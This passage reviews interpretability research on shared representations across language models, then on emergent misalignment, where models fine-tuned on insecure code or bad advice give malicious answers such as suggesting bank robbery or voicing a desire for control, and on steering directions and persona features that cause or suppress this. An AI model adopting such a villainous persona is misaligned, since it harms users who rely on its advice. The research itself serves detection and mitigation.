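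Matching individual neurons by their correlation can miss a shared representation. Suppose one network has a neuron that encodes how far east an agent is and another that encodes how far north, while a second network has neurons that encode its position along the north-east and north-west directions. Either pair determines the agent's position. But if the east and north coordinates vary independently and by the same amount, no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

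A fitted map would find the match. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activations, with one row for each input. The Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection $W$ that brings $X$ as close as possible to $Y$:

$$\min_W \|XW-Y\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W^TW=I.$$

The solution is $W=UV^T$, where $U\Sigma V^T$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^TY$. Researchers then test the map on new inputs, for example by rotating the first model's activations for a sentence and checking whether the closest point in the second model belongs to the same sentence. An unrestricted $W$ can fit the original sentences more closely, but it can also distort the angles between their activations.

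Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares overall geometry without fitting a map. After subtracting each column's average from $X$ and $Y$, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^TY\|^2}{\|X^TX\|\,\|Y^TY\|},$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, it lists how similar each model makes every pair of inputs, then compares the two lists. The score is 1 when the geometries are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

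To compare individual features, researchers often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b+\sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction that represents one feature, $z_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and $b$ is a constant. Almost all the $z_i$ are zero on any one input. If two dictionaries describe the same model, researchers can compare their directions, and often count two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46°). Directions in different models can't be compared this way, so researchers instead check whether the features are active on the same text.

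None of these measures shows how a network uses its features. To compare circuits, researchers have to change activations and see whether the effects match.

### Why controls matter

Unrelated networks can get high CKA scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the CKA of independent random data grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of inputs. Wider models can therefore look more alike just because they are wider. If both networks have $d$ dimensions and there are $n$ inputs, the expected score for random data is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, two tables of random numbers would score about 0.5.

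Deeper models have a similar advantage because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each offer 900 chances to find a high score.

Shuffling corrects for both effects. Gröger and colleagues keep one model's activations in order, shuffle the other's so that the rows no longer belong to the same inputs, and repeat the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They then count only the part of the real score $s$ that exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below:

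$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) grouped short texts into eight categories and found that the similarities between categories were largely the same across five language models, with an average correlation of 0.81. When they shuffled the category labels as a control, the correlation still averaged 0.63, because even random groups of texts share properties such as typical word length. They therefore compared individual texts instead.

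A similarity score can exceed its control even when the representations differ in important ways. CKA depends most on the directions in which activations vary most, so it can miss differences in how representations encode finer distinctions. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used several measures to compare the layers of Qwen3-8B with one another. Linear CKA made most of the middle and late layers look almost the same, while the other measures revealed differences between them.

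### Comparisons of language models

Some of the best evidence for shared feature directions comes from models each trained on only one language. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) mainly studied the Goldfish models, which share a design but have separate vocabularies and training texts. Across 36 language pairs, the average CKA at the final layer was 0.78 for translated sentences and 0.17 for mismatched ones. Five larger monolingual models from different research groups showed a similar gap, with 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for mismatched sentences.

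For each pair of languages, Zhou and colleagues fitted a rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences. On new sentences, the rotation found the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. An unrestricted linear map had a smaller average error but found the right translation only 81.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the linear map does worse because it distorts angles that the rotation preserves.

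They also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They gave an English model a prompt about one country's capital, took the activations at the country's name, and rotated them. They then replaced a German model's activations for a different country with the rotated ones. In 85% of cases, the German model became more likely to name the first country's capital. The figure was 98% when the replacement activations came from the German model itself, and about 50% when they were random.

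Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the model's prediction, but their measure only requires the probability of the new answer to rise. They also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, partly to maximise success, which may inflate the results. But with a fixed starting layer, the rotation still did better than random activations on all seven types of fact they tried, although the difference was clear for only four. The rotation came from whole sentences yet carried usable information about a single word, which is stronger evidence of a shared feature than a high CKA score.

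Gabriel and colleagues compared five models with more varied designs. Four were transformers, each from a different organisation, and the fifth was Mamba, a state-space model, which compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory instead of using attention. The researchers rotated all five models' activations towards their common average, so that no single model served as the standard. At the final layer, they could use a text's position in one model to identify the same text in another 91% of the time with one set of texts and 93% with a second. Guessing would have succeeded about 3% of the time.

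The method worked much worse in the middle layers, where it identified the right text 26% to 40% of the time. Separate linear maps for each pair of models were right 56% to 67% of the time, so these layers have more in common than rotations can capture. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that rotations worked best in the middle layers. Their models shared a design, and they fitted each rotation on thousands of sentences, whereas Gabriel and colleagues used 128 texts at a time. Either difference might explain the conflict.

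The shared space also did poorly on mathematical notation. Gabriel and colleagues tested it on kinds of text they had not used to fit the rotations, with ten examples of each. It identified 90% of commands and lists but only 30% of mathematical expressions, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy on ordinary prose full of numbers was 81%, so symbols seem to be a bigger problem than numbers. The low score on mathematics may be due to the text used for fitting rather than the models themselves. When the researchers included computer code and foreign languages in the fitting, accuracy on new examples of those rose from 45% to 84%, but they did not report the same experiment for mathematics.

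*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared features more directly by training one dictionary for four language models: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, which translated its activations into dictionary entries and back, but each entry had to stand for the same feature in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate dictionaries did. The activity of its entries was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as the activity of features that were learned separately and then matched.

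Some of this agreement comes from the training method, which made the models use the same dictionary entries and rewarded reconstructing one model's activations from another's. A fairer test is to apply the dictionary to a model that had no part in creating it. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company. The frozen dictionary reconstructed that model's activations about as well as one made specially for it. This is impressive, though a flexible encoder and decoder can account for some of the fit.

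The shared dictionary features did not always have quite the same functional role in different models. Each feature had one score for how it relates to the model's input and another for how it relates to the output. Between models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48.

One measure suggests even less agreement between model families. Specht and colleagues grouped words in context into clusters and found that the clusters matched well across Qwen models of different sizes but not across models from different families. In a typical layer, more than half of the words did not fall into any cluster, so the result covers only part of what the models represent. In contrast, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that six language models ranked the similarities between descriptions of images almost identically. Even for images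 in the same category, the correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. Both findings can hold because models can agree about whole descriptions while handling single words differently.

### Dictionaries that disagree

Sparse autoencoders offer the most detailed comparisons, but their results often change when training is repeated. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) reports that the two shared just 30% of their features.

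In a much larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half the features were "stable", meaning they appeared in at least 95% of the others, and a tenth were "unstable", meaning they appeared in no more than 5%.

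These proportions depend heavily on the type of sparse autoencoder. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2. A TopK autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, a vanilla autoencoder discourages feature activity in general, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate cut-off for each feature.

| Type | Active features per input | Variation explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
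|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Lim and colleagues saw an even larger effect in a small model, Pythia-70m. With 64 active features per input, 64% of features were stable across three runs, but with 256, only 3.4% were. Most features in the 256 setting were almost never active, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Dictionary size may matter too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched between runs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also allowed twice as many active features.

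More training data helps features match across dictionaries, up to a point. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read. In one setup for the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. But the dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. A dictionary can therefore be good at reconstruction before its individual features are stable.

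Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data end up with the same features as the data grow. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, in any order. If dictionaries with different features are equally good, extra data need not make the runs agree. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

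### The model or the measuring tool

The language model stayed the same in all these experiments, so the disagreement between dictionaries must come from the measuring tool rather than from a difference between models. However, the tool may be unstable because no one set of features describes the model better than the others.

For example, suppose the features in one dictionary point at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, and those in another point at 60°, 180° and 300°. Adding positive multiples of the features in either dictionary can produce every point in the plane. But each feature is 60° from its nearest neighbours in the other dictionary, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of the features match.

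Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run. They then built artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that instability can arise this way, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

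The tool alone does not explain why the features are stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared. Automatic descriptions of this copy's features could still score well, so a convincing description is not evidence that a feature is real. Lim and colleagues rotated one dictionary at random, which kept its internal arrangement but broke its link to the other dictionary, and no features matched. In the original dictionaries with 64 active features, matching features were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90.

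Stable features also contribute more to the model's predictions. Removing them damaged those predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features more often responded to details such as a particular string of letters. The removal results are averages over ordinary text, so a particular unstable feature could still be important in an unusual situation.

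Instability at the level of single features is therefore mostly a problem with the tool, and changing the tool can reduce it. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs and built new dictionaries from the ones that recurred most often. After a little more training, these explained nearly as much variation as standard dictionaries. Comparing features across models first requires a baseline for how well two dictionaries for the same model agree. If they match on only 30% of features, a 30% match between two different models isn't evidence that the models differ.

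### Shared circuits

There is less evidence about circuits, and it is mixed. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how language models with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. In the Qwen models, a few attention heads (parts of a transformer that move information between words) produced the signal needed for the task. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. These models may be multiple realizers of number comparison, but mechanisms in different locations may still be of the same kind, as with hearing in birds and mammals. Researchers would need to show that the steps differ as well as their location.

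*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports a more favourable result for vision models, using a method that learns features shared by two models, both within and across layers. A few hundred shared features were typically enough to produce 89% to 98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both models. The models therefore have enough in common to do most of the task. They may still have other ways of doing it, since Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that were each sufficient within a single tiny network.

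### Why networks might converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and learn from more data, even if one learns from text and another from images. They attribute this to the networks all approaching the same statistical model of the world that produced the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

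"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images. For each image, it found the ten other images most similar to it according to a vision model, then counted how many of their captions were among the ten most similar to the image's own caption according to a language model. Better language models had more overlap with vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled controls for 204 pairs of models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close together but not on how far apart those items are, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

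Koepke and colleagues doubt that image and language models agree as much as tests on small sets suggest. With only 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set, so models can agree on them by getting broad categories right. When they searched among 15 million items instead, the average overlap between an image model's nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many items to choose from, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Overlap stayed much higher between pairs of language models and between pairs of vision models, at 35% to 62% in the larger collections.

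The link with ability is also uncertain. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting text. These results count against the idea that every kind of model will eventually reach the same representation. Language models could still be strongly similar to one another, and those similarities matter more for comparing the goals of AI agents built on them.

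The contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins put forward in 2024, is another reason to expect convergence. The harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, so any two that succeed are more likely to be alike. Similarly, 50 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2, but only three are divisible by 2, 3 and 5. Polger and Shapiro made a similar point about convergent evolution.

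In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map plus a constant translates one network's activations into the other's. They call the networks strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from rescaling. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit used for the task in the first of those layers has a match in the other network.

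The proof for ReLUs relies on the fact that a ReLU's output bends where its input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or tilt the output but cannot remove the bend or move it to different inputs. So if the networks still match after the ReLUs, they must bend at the same inputs. If the task needs at least $m$ such units in a layer of $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units must match. A second set of theorems shows that, for hard enough tasks and networks with no spare units, weak alignment at the last layer forces alignment in all the earlier ones.

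The principle is plausible, but these theorems may not be very informative about large language models, which probably have much spare capacity. The theorems also assume at least one layer where a linear map works, and their approximate versions still need a close match. For goals, the principle suggests that mechanisms will recur more widely when the goal is more demanding. Many different circuits could lead an agent out of a small maze, but far fewer could reliably pursue one goal through all the situations that a general-purpose assistant meets.

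A third explanation is that the models learn from similar data. Language models train on overlapping collections of web pages, so some shared features may reflect shared text. Identical text is not necessary, since the monolingual models aligned even though Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1% English in the training data of the main non-English models. But texts in different languages describe many of the same people, places and events. The alignment was also stronger between languages with similar grammar, and grammatical distance predicted it better than model quality did. This fits an explanation based on similar data at least as well as one based on better models of the world.

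### The Umwelt hypothesis

The main rival to the Platonic hypothesis is one that Bosch, Sommers and colleagues proposed in April 2026 in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that a system's representations depend on constraints such as its senses, goals, resources and the data it learns from, and that two systems share representations to the extent that they share constraints. The term comes from biology, where an animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see.

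If all good models are approaching one ideal representation, their remaining differences should mostly be errors and should shrink as the models improve. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many differences to be systematic and useful. For example, a network that identifies dog breeds needs different features from one that detects tumours, but neither has a worse model of the world. Vision networks also differ from people in a consistent way, tending to rely more on texture.

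Several of the comparisons between language models fit this view. Mamba's nearest neighbours matched those of the four transformers less closely than the transformers' matched one another, and models in the Qwen family resembled each other more than they resembled other models. However, researchers could use the hypothesis to explain almost any result afterwards by citing a constraint that the models do or do not share. Bosch and colleagues also accept that some features may be universal. To test their view, researchers would have to predict which constraints matter, then vary them one at a time, for example by training different architectures on identical data and checking whether the differences persist as the networks improve.

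Both hypotheses predict that two chatbots trained with similar methods on similar web text will share many features. Their predictions differ for systems with less in common, such as a language model and a maze agent trained only on images. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the two should represent reaching the exit in increasingly similar ways as they improve, whereas on Bosch and colleagues' view they may never do so, however capable they become.

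## Whether goal-related structures recur across models

Two agents can represent the world the same way and still pursue different goals. An agent that seeks cheese and an agent that avoids it both have to encode where the cheese is, so finding the same cheese feature in both would not show that they share a goal. Most features that researchers have matched across language models likewise represent countries, topics or kinds of text. A model needs these features to predict text, whatever its developers later train it to do.

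Zhou and colleagues used activations from an English model to change a German model's answers about capital cities. A similar experiment could give better evidence about goals. Researchers could take two separately trained maze agents, find the state that makes the first head for a coin instead of a gem, and translate it into the second agent's activations. If both agents realize the goal in the same way, the second should head for the coin wherever it is and still find its way around the walls. A random change of the same size should not have that effect.

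Each study below carries out part of such a test. Most of them are about the tendency of some badly trained chatbots to behave like villains, which is slightly different from a goal.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they asked the model for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

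How often this happens depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 they had fixed in advance. The context of the training examples also matters. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

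Many researchers describe what the model acquires as a persona, a set of traits that tend to go together in one kind of character. A persona is only a proxy for a goal, because it may be largely a way of speaking. The usual test grades single replies to questions such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. It doesn't check whether the model, when blocked, finds another way to cause the same harm.

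How the misbehaviour spreads also gives some reason for doubt. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples from one combination of field (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to a new field than to a new task. We might expect a model that aimed to harm its users to do so in a summary as well as in advice, although a summary leaves less room for harm.

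A disposition to give harmful answers is the best available case for studying whether goal-related structures recur across models. It resembles a goal in that it shows up across many situations, and researchers can deliberately produce it in different models.

### Fine-tunes of one starting model

Anna Soligo and colleagues made the best-known claim of recurrence in 2025. They fine-tuned one model on several harmful datasets. For each version, they found a direction by subtracting its average activations for aligned answers from its average activations for misaligned ones:

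$$v=\bar h_{\text{misaligned}}-\bar h_{\text{aligned}}.$$

By Nadaf's account, the cosine similarity between these directions was above 0.8 in all but four layers, which is an angle of less than 37°. Random directions in a space of that size would be almost perpendicular. Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction from the activations, using

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. In one fine-tune, this cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. The same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment from fine-tunes that had learned from other data.

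Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a possible reason for this convergence. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. They steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity rose most and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The change in this feature alone also separated all the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones.

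Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many personas from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens a persona that makes such answers likely, and the model takes on that persona's other traits too. The mixture of strengthened features varied between datasets. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive mixture and behaviour. Models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control, whereas those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

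In each of these studies, all the fine-tunes started from the same network. Nadaf, writing in July 2026, points out that Soligo and colleagues used independent datasets but not independent starting models. The changes that converged were all made to a common starting point, so the result provides little evidence about whether two separately trained models would share the direction.

Nadaf's experiments support the idea that the shared part comes from the starting model. Nadaf ran the same replies through an unmodified copy of Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Only the instruction differed, so the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences for each of four unrelated topics. The sets overlapped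 by 0.513 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random sets score about 0.0008.

When Nadaf removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the model before fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The fine-tuned model therefore used directions that the original model already had.

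It is still unclear what that something is. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in the training data, and Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so the finished model may have other ways to produce it.

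Two networks could represent something with the same direction but compute it differently, so Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three of the 368 heads they tested were among the five with the largest effect in every fine-tune.

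If the three top fives were drawn at random, the chance that any head would appear in all of them would be less than 1 in 1,000. That estimate is too low, because all the top heads came from the six layers just below the one where Haseeb and Tahir took their measurement. If only the 96 heads in those layers could score well, the chance would still be only about 1 in 70.

The heads also affected behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the original model's outputs, and compared this with doing the same to random heads from the same layers.

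| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Finally, they transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes and measured each model's preference for fixed misaligned replies over aligned ones. On average, another model's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching locations alone, because it shows that the heads have roughly the same effect in each model. But the tests used only nine questions, and the heads' locations match because the models are fine-tuned copies of one network.

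However, fine-tunes of the same model do not always share a direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., August 2026) compared fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, in line with the earlier claim. But the directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular, with a similarity of −0.04. The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer code, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

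They then found that, in the medical fine-tune of Olmo, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. A correction made for one fine-tune can therefore be harmful in another, even when both started from the same model. The comparison did not include a random direction, so it does not show whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction.

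Li and colleagues also argue that the model does not take on a general evil persona. After fine-tuning, models gave more evil answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training examples. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73. When they instead told models to act evil, the correlation showed no consistent pattern, ranging from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. This is a good objection to the view that fine-tuning gives the whole model a new character. It is weaker against Wang and colleagues' account, since training could strengthen a persona more in some contexts than in others.

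The medical and insecure-code versions of Olmo look like a candidate for multiple realization, because both misbehave broadly and their directions differ. But they might fail Polger and Shapiro's sameness condition. In GPT-4o, insecure code and bad advice led to different kinds of misbehaviour. If the same is true of Olmo, its two versions may have different dispositions that a single misalignment score does not distinguish.

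### Carrying directions between model families

Testing whether the structure recurs more widely requires separately trained models. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, June 2026) fine-tuned four small models from different companies on the same insecure code. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families and had 1 to 3 billion parameters.

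Syed measured misalignment by counting how many of 115 responses contained stray code or references to insecure programming. Each original model produced four such responses, and the fine-tuned versions produced 43 to 76. This count is an even more indirect proxy for a goal than a persona is, since a model can put code in the wrong place without pursuing any goal.

For each model, Syed subtracted the original model's average final-layer activations from those of the fine-tuned version to get a misalignment direction. To carry a direction to another model, Syed fitted a linear map $W$ from one model's activations to the other's,

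$$X_{\text{target}}\approx X_{\text{source}}W,$$

and applied it to the direction, so that $v_{\text{target}}=v_{\text{source}}W$. Syed then subtracted the result from the second model's activations as it answered.

The controls were random directions and perpendicular directions of the same length as the one under test. Syed counted a direction as specific only if every control had less than half its effect. The table shows all four tests within a model and the six of the twelve tests between models that had a substantial effect.

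| Source of direction | Model steered | Responses with stray code, before → after | Reduction | Random control reached half the effect? | Perpendicular control reached half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 70 → 32 | 38 | No | No |
| Llama | Llama | 83 → 32 | 51 | No | No |
| Ministral | Ministral | 55 → 17 | 38 | No | No |
| Gemma | Gemma | 49 → 28 | 21 | In one of four runs | No |
| Gemma | Qwen | 70 → 27 | 43 | Yes | No |
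| Qwen | Llama | 79 → 33 | 46 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma | Llama | 79 → 56 | 23 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen | Ministral | 55 → 30 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma | Ministral | 55 → 35 | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Ministral | Llama | 82 → 69 | 13 | Yes | Yes |

In the last six rows, translated directions removed between 13 and 46 of the unwanted responses, about as many as directions from the model itself. But random directions did at least half as well every time, and Syed describes their effects as comparable. The translated directions influenced behaviour, but not by targeting anything the two models shared. Without the random directions as controls, these results would look like impressive evidence of a shared structure.

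The length of the directions probably explains much of this. Random directions changed at most two responses in the tests within Qwen, Llama and Ministral, yet these were the three models that random directions disrupted in the tests between models. A random direction has no link to any source model, so the main thing that can differ between the two sets of tests is its length. The translated directions were probably longer, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

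The effects were also lopsided. Gemma's direction affected all three other models, but none of their directions affected Gemma. A single shared structure would more naturally work both ways, although a poor map into Gemma could also produce this pattern.

The failure does not show that the models work differently, either. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts, far fewer than Zhou and colleagues used, although the activations have more than a thousand dimensions. A better map might transfer something specific. Syed notes that other researchers used a more flexible method to transfer a direction for sycophancy (flattering agreement) between Llama and Qwen, but they did not include random controls.

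Detecting a disposition in another model seems easier than controlling it. Syed also used the translated directions to tell aligned from misaligned activations, with 72% to 92% accuracy for the nine pairs where the target was not Gemma. This fits the earlier finding in *Rift* that a lie detector transferred well between model families. A detector needs only some difference that correlates with the disposition, whereas steering has to change something that produces it.

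### Persona features in four models

Another approach is to look for persona features separately in each model and then compare what the features do. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), repeating much of OpenAI's analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared the results with versions trained on good advice in the same fields.

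The same broad categories of features changed in every model. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. The researchers sorted the features by hand, using short descriptions mostly generated automatically. Most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with misalignment.

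They then steered the aligned models with about 30 promising features each. The strongest feature was different in every model.

| Model | Features that induced misalignment, out of those selected | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
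| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 24.6% |

Random features did much worse relative to the selected ones here than in Syed's experiment. In the three models where Vetter and colleagues tried them, randomly chosen features from the same pool induced misalignment in an average of 0.2% of answers or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. So particular features in each model control misalignment, though this result doesn't show whether they are the same features across models.

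Whether the structures recur depends on how specifically they are described. All four models have "features for bad characters", but the individual features do not obviously match across models. For example, a feature for moralising about gender differs from one for political praise. Some of the mismatch may also come from the sparse autoencoders, since two dictionaries for the same model can differ.

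In one experiment, instead of comparing features directly, they collected web documents that strongly activated Gemma 3's jailbreak feature, had another model write new questions and answers based on them, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 on the result. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for examples based on one of its own features. When Gemma 3 was fine-tuned instead, the rates were 5.8% with Gemma 2's examples and 10.4% with its own. Examples based on text that activates a bad character in one model can therefore help produce one in the other. However, both models come from Google and may have learned from similar data.

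### Maps and plans in a language-model agent

Personas leave out much of what a goal does, such as combining with information about the world to produce a plan. Arghal and colleagues looked for these parts in GPT-OSS-20B as it moved towards the goal square on a grid.

The probe that reconstructed the model's map identified about 70% of the squares correctly. A simpler linear probe got only 39% right on grids where the first probe got 76%, so the model does not seem to store the map as simple directions in its activations. The map was also imprecise. The probe typically placed the goal within two squares of its true position but often missed the walls.

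The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. The decoder got the next move right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterward, compared with 25% for guessing. But it was better at longer sequences before the model reasoned, when it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to replace a rough picture of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

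These results come from one model, so they cannot show recurrence, but they can guide what researchers look for in a second model. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied already allows a rough comparison. Editing a single layer was enough to redirect that agent, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B the researchers had to alter activations in every layer at once to change the moves.

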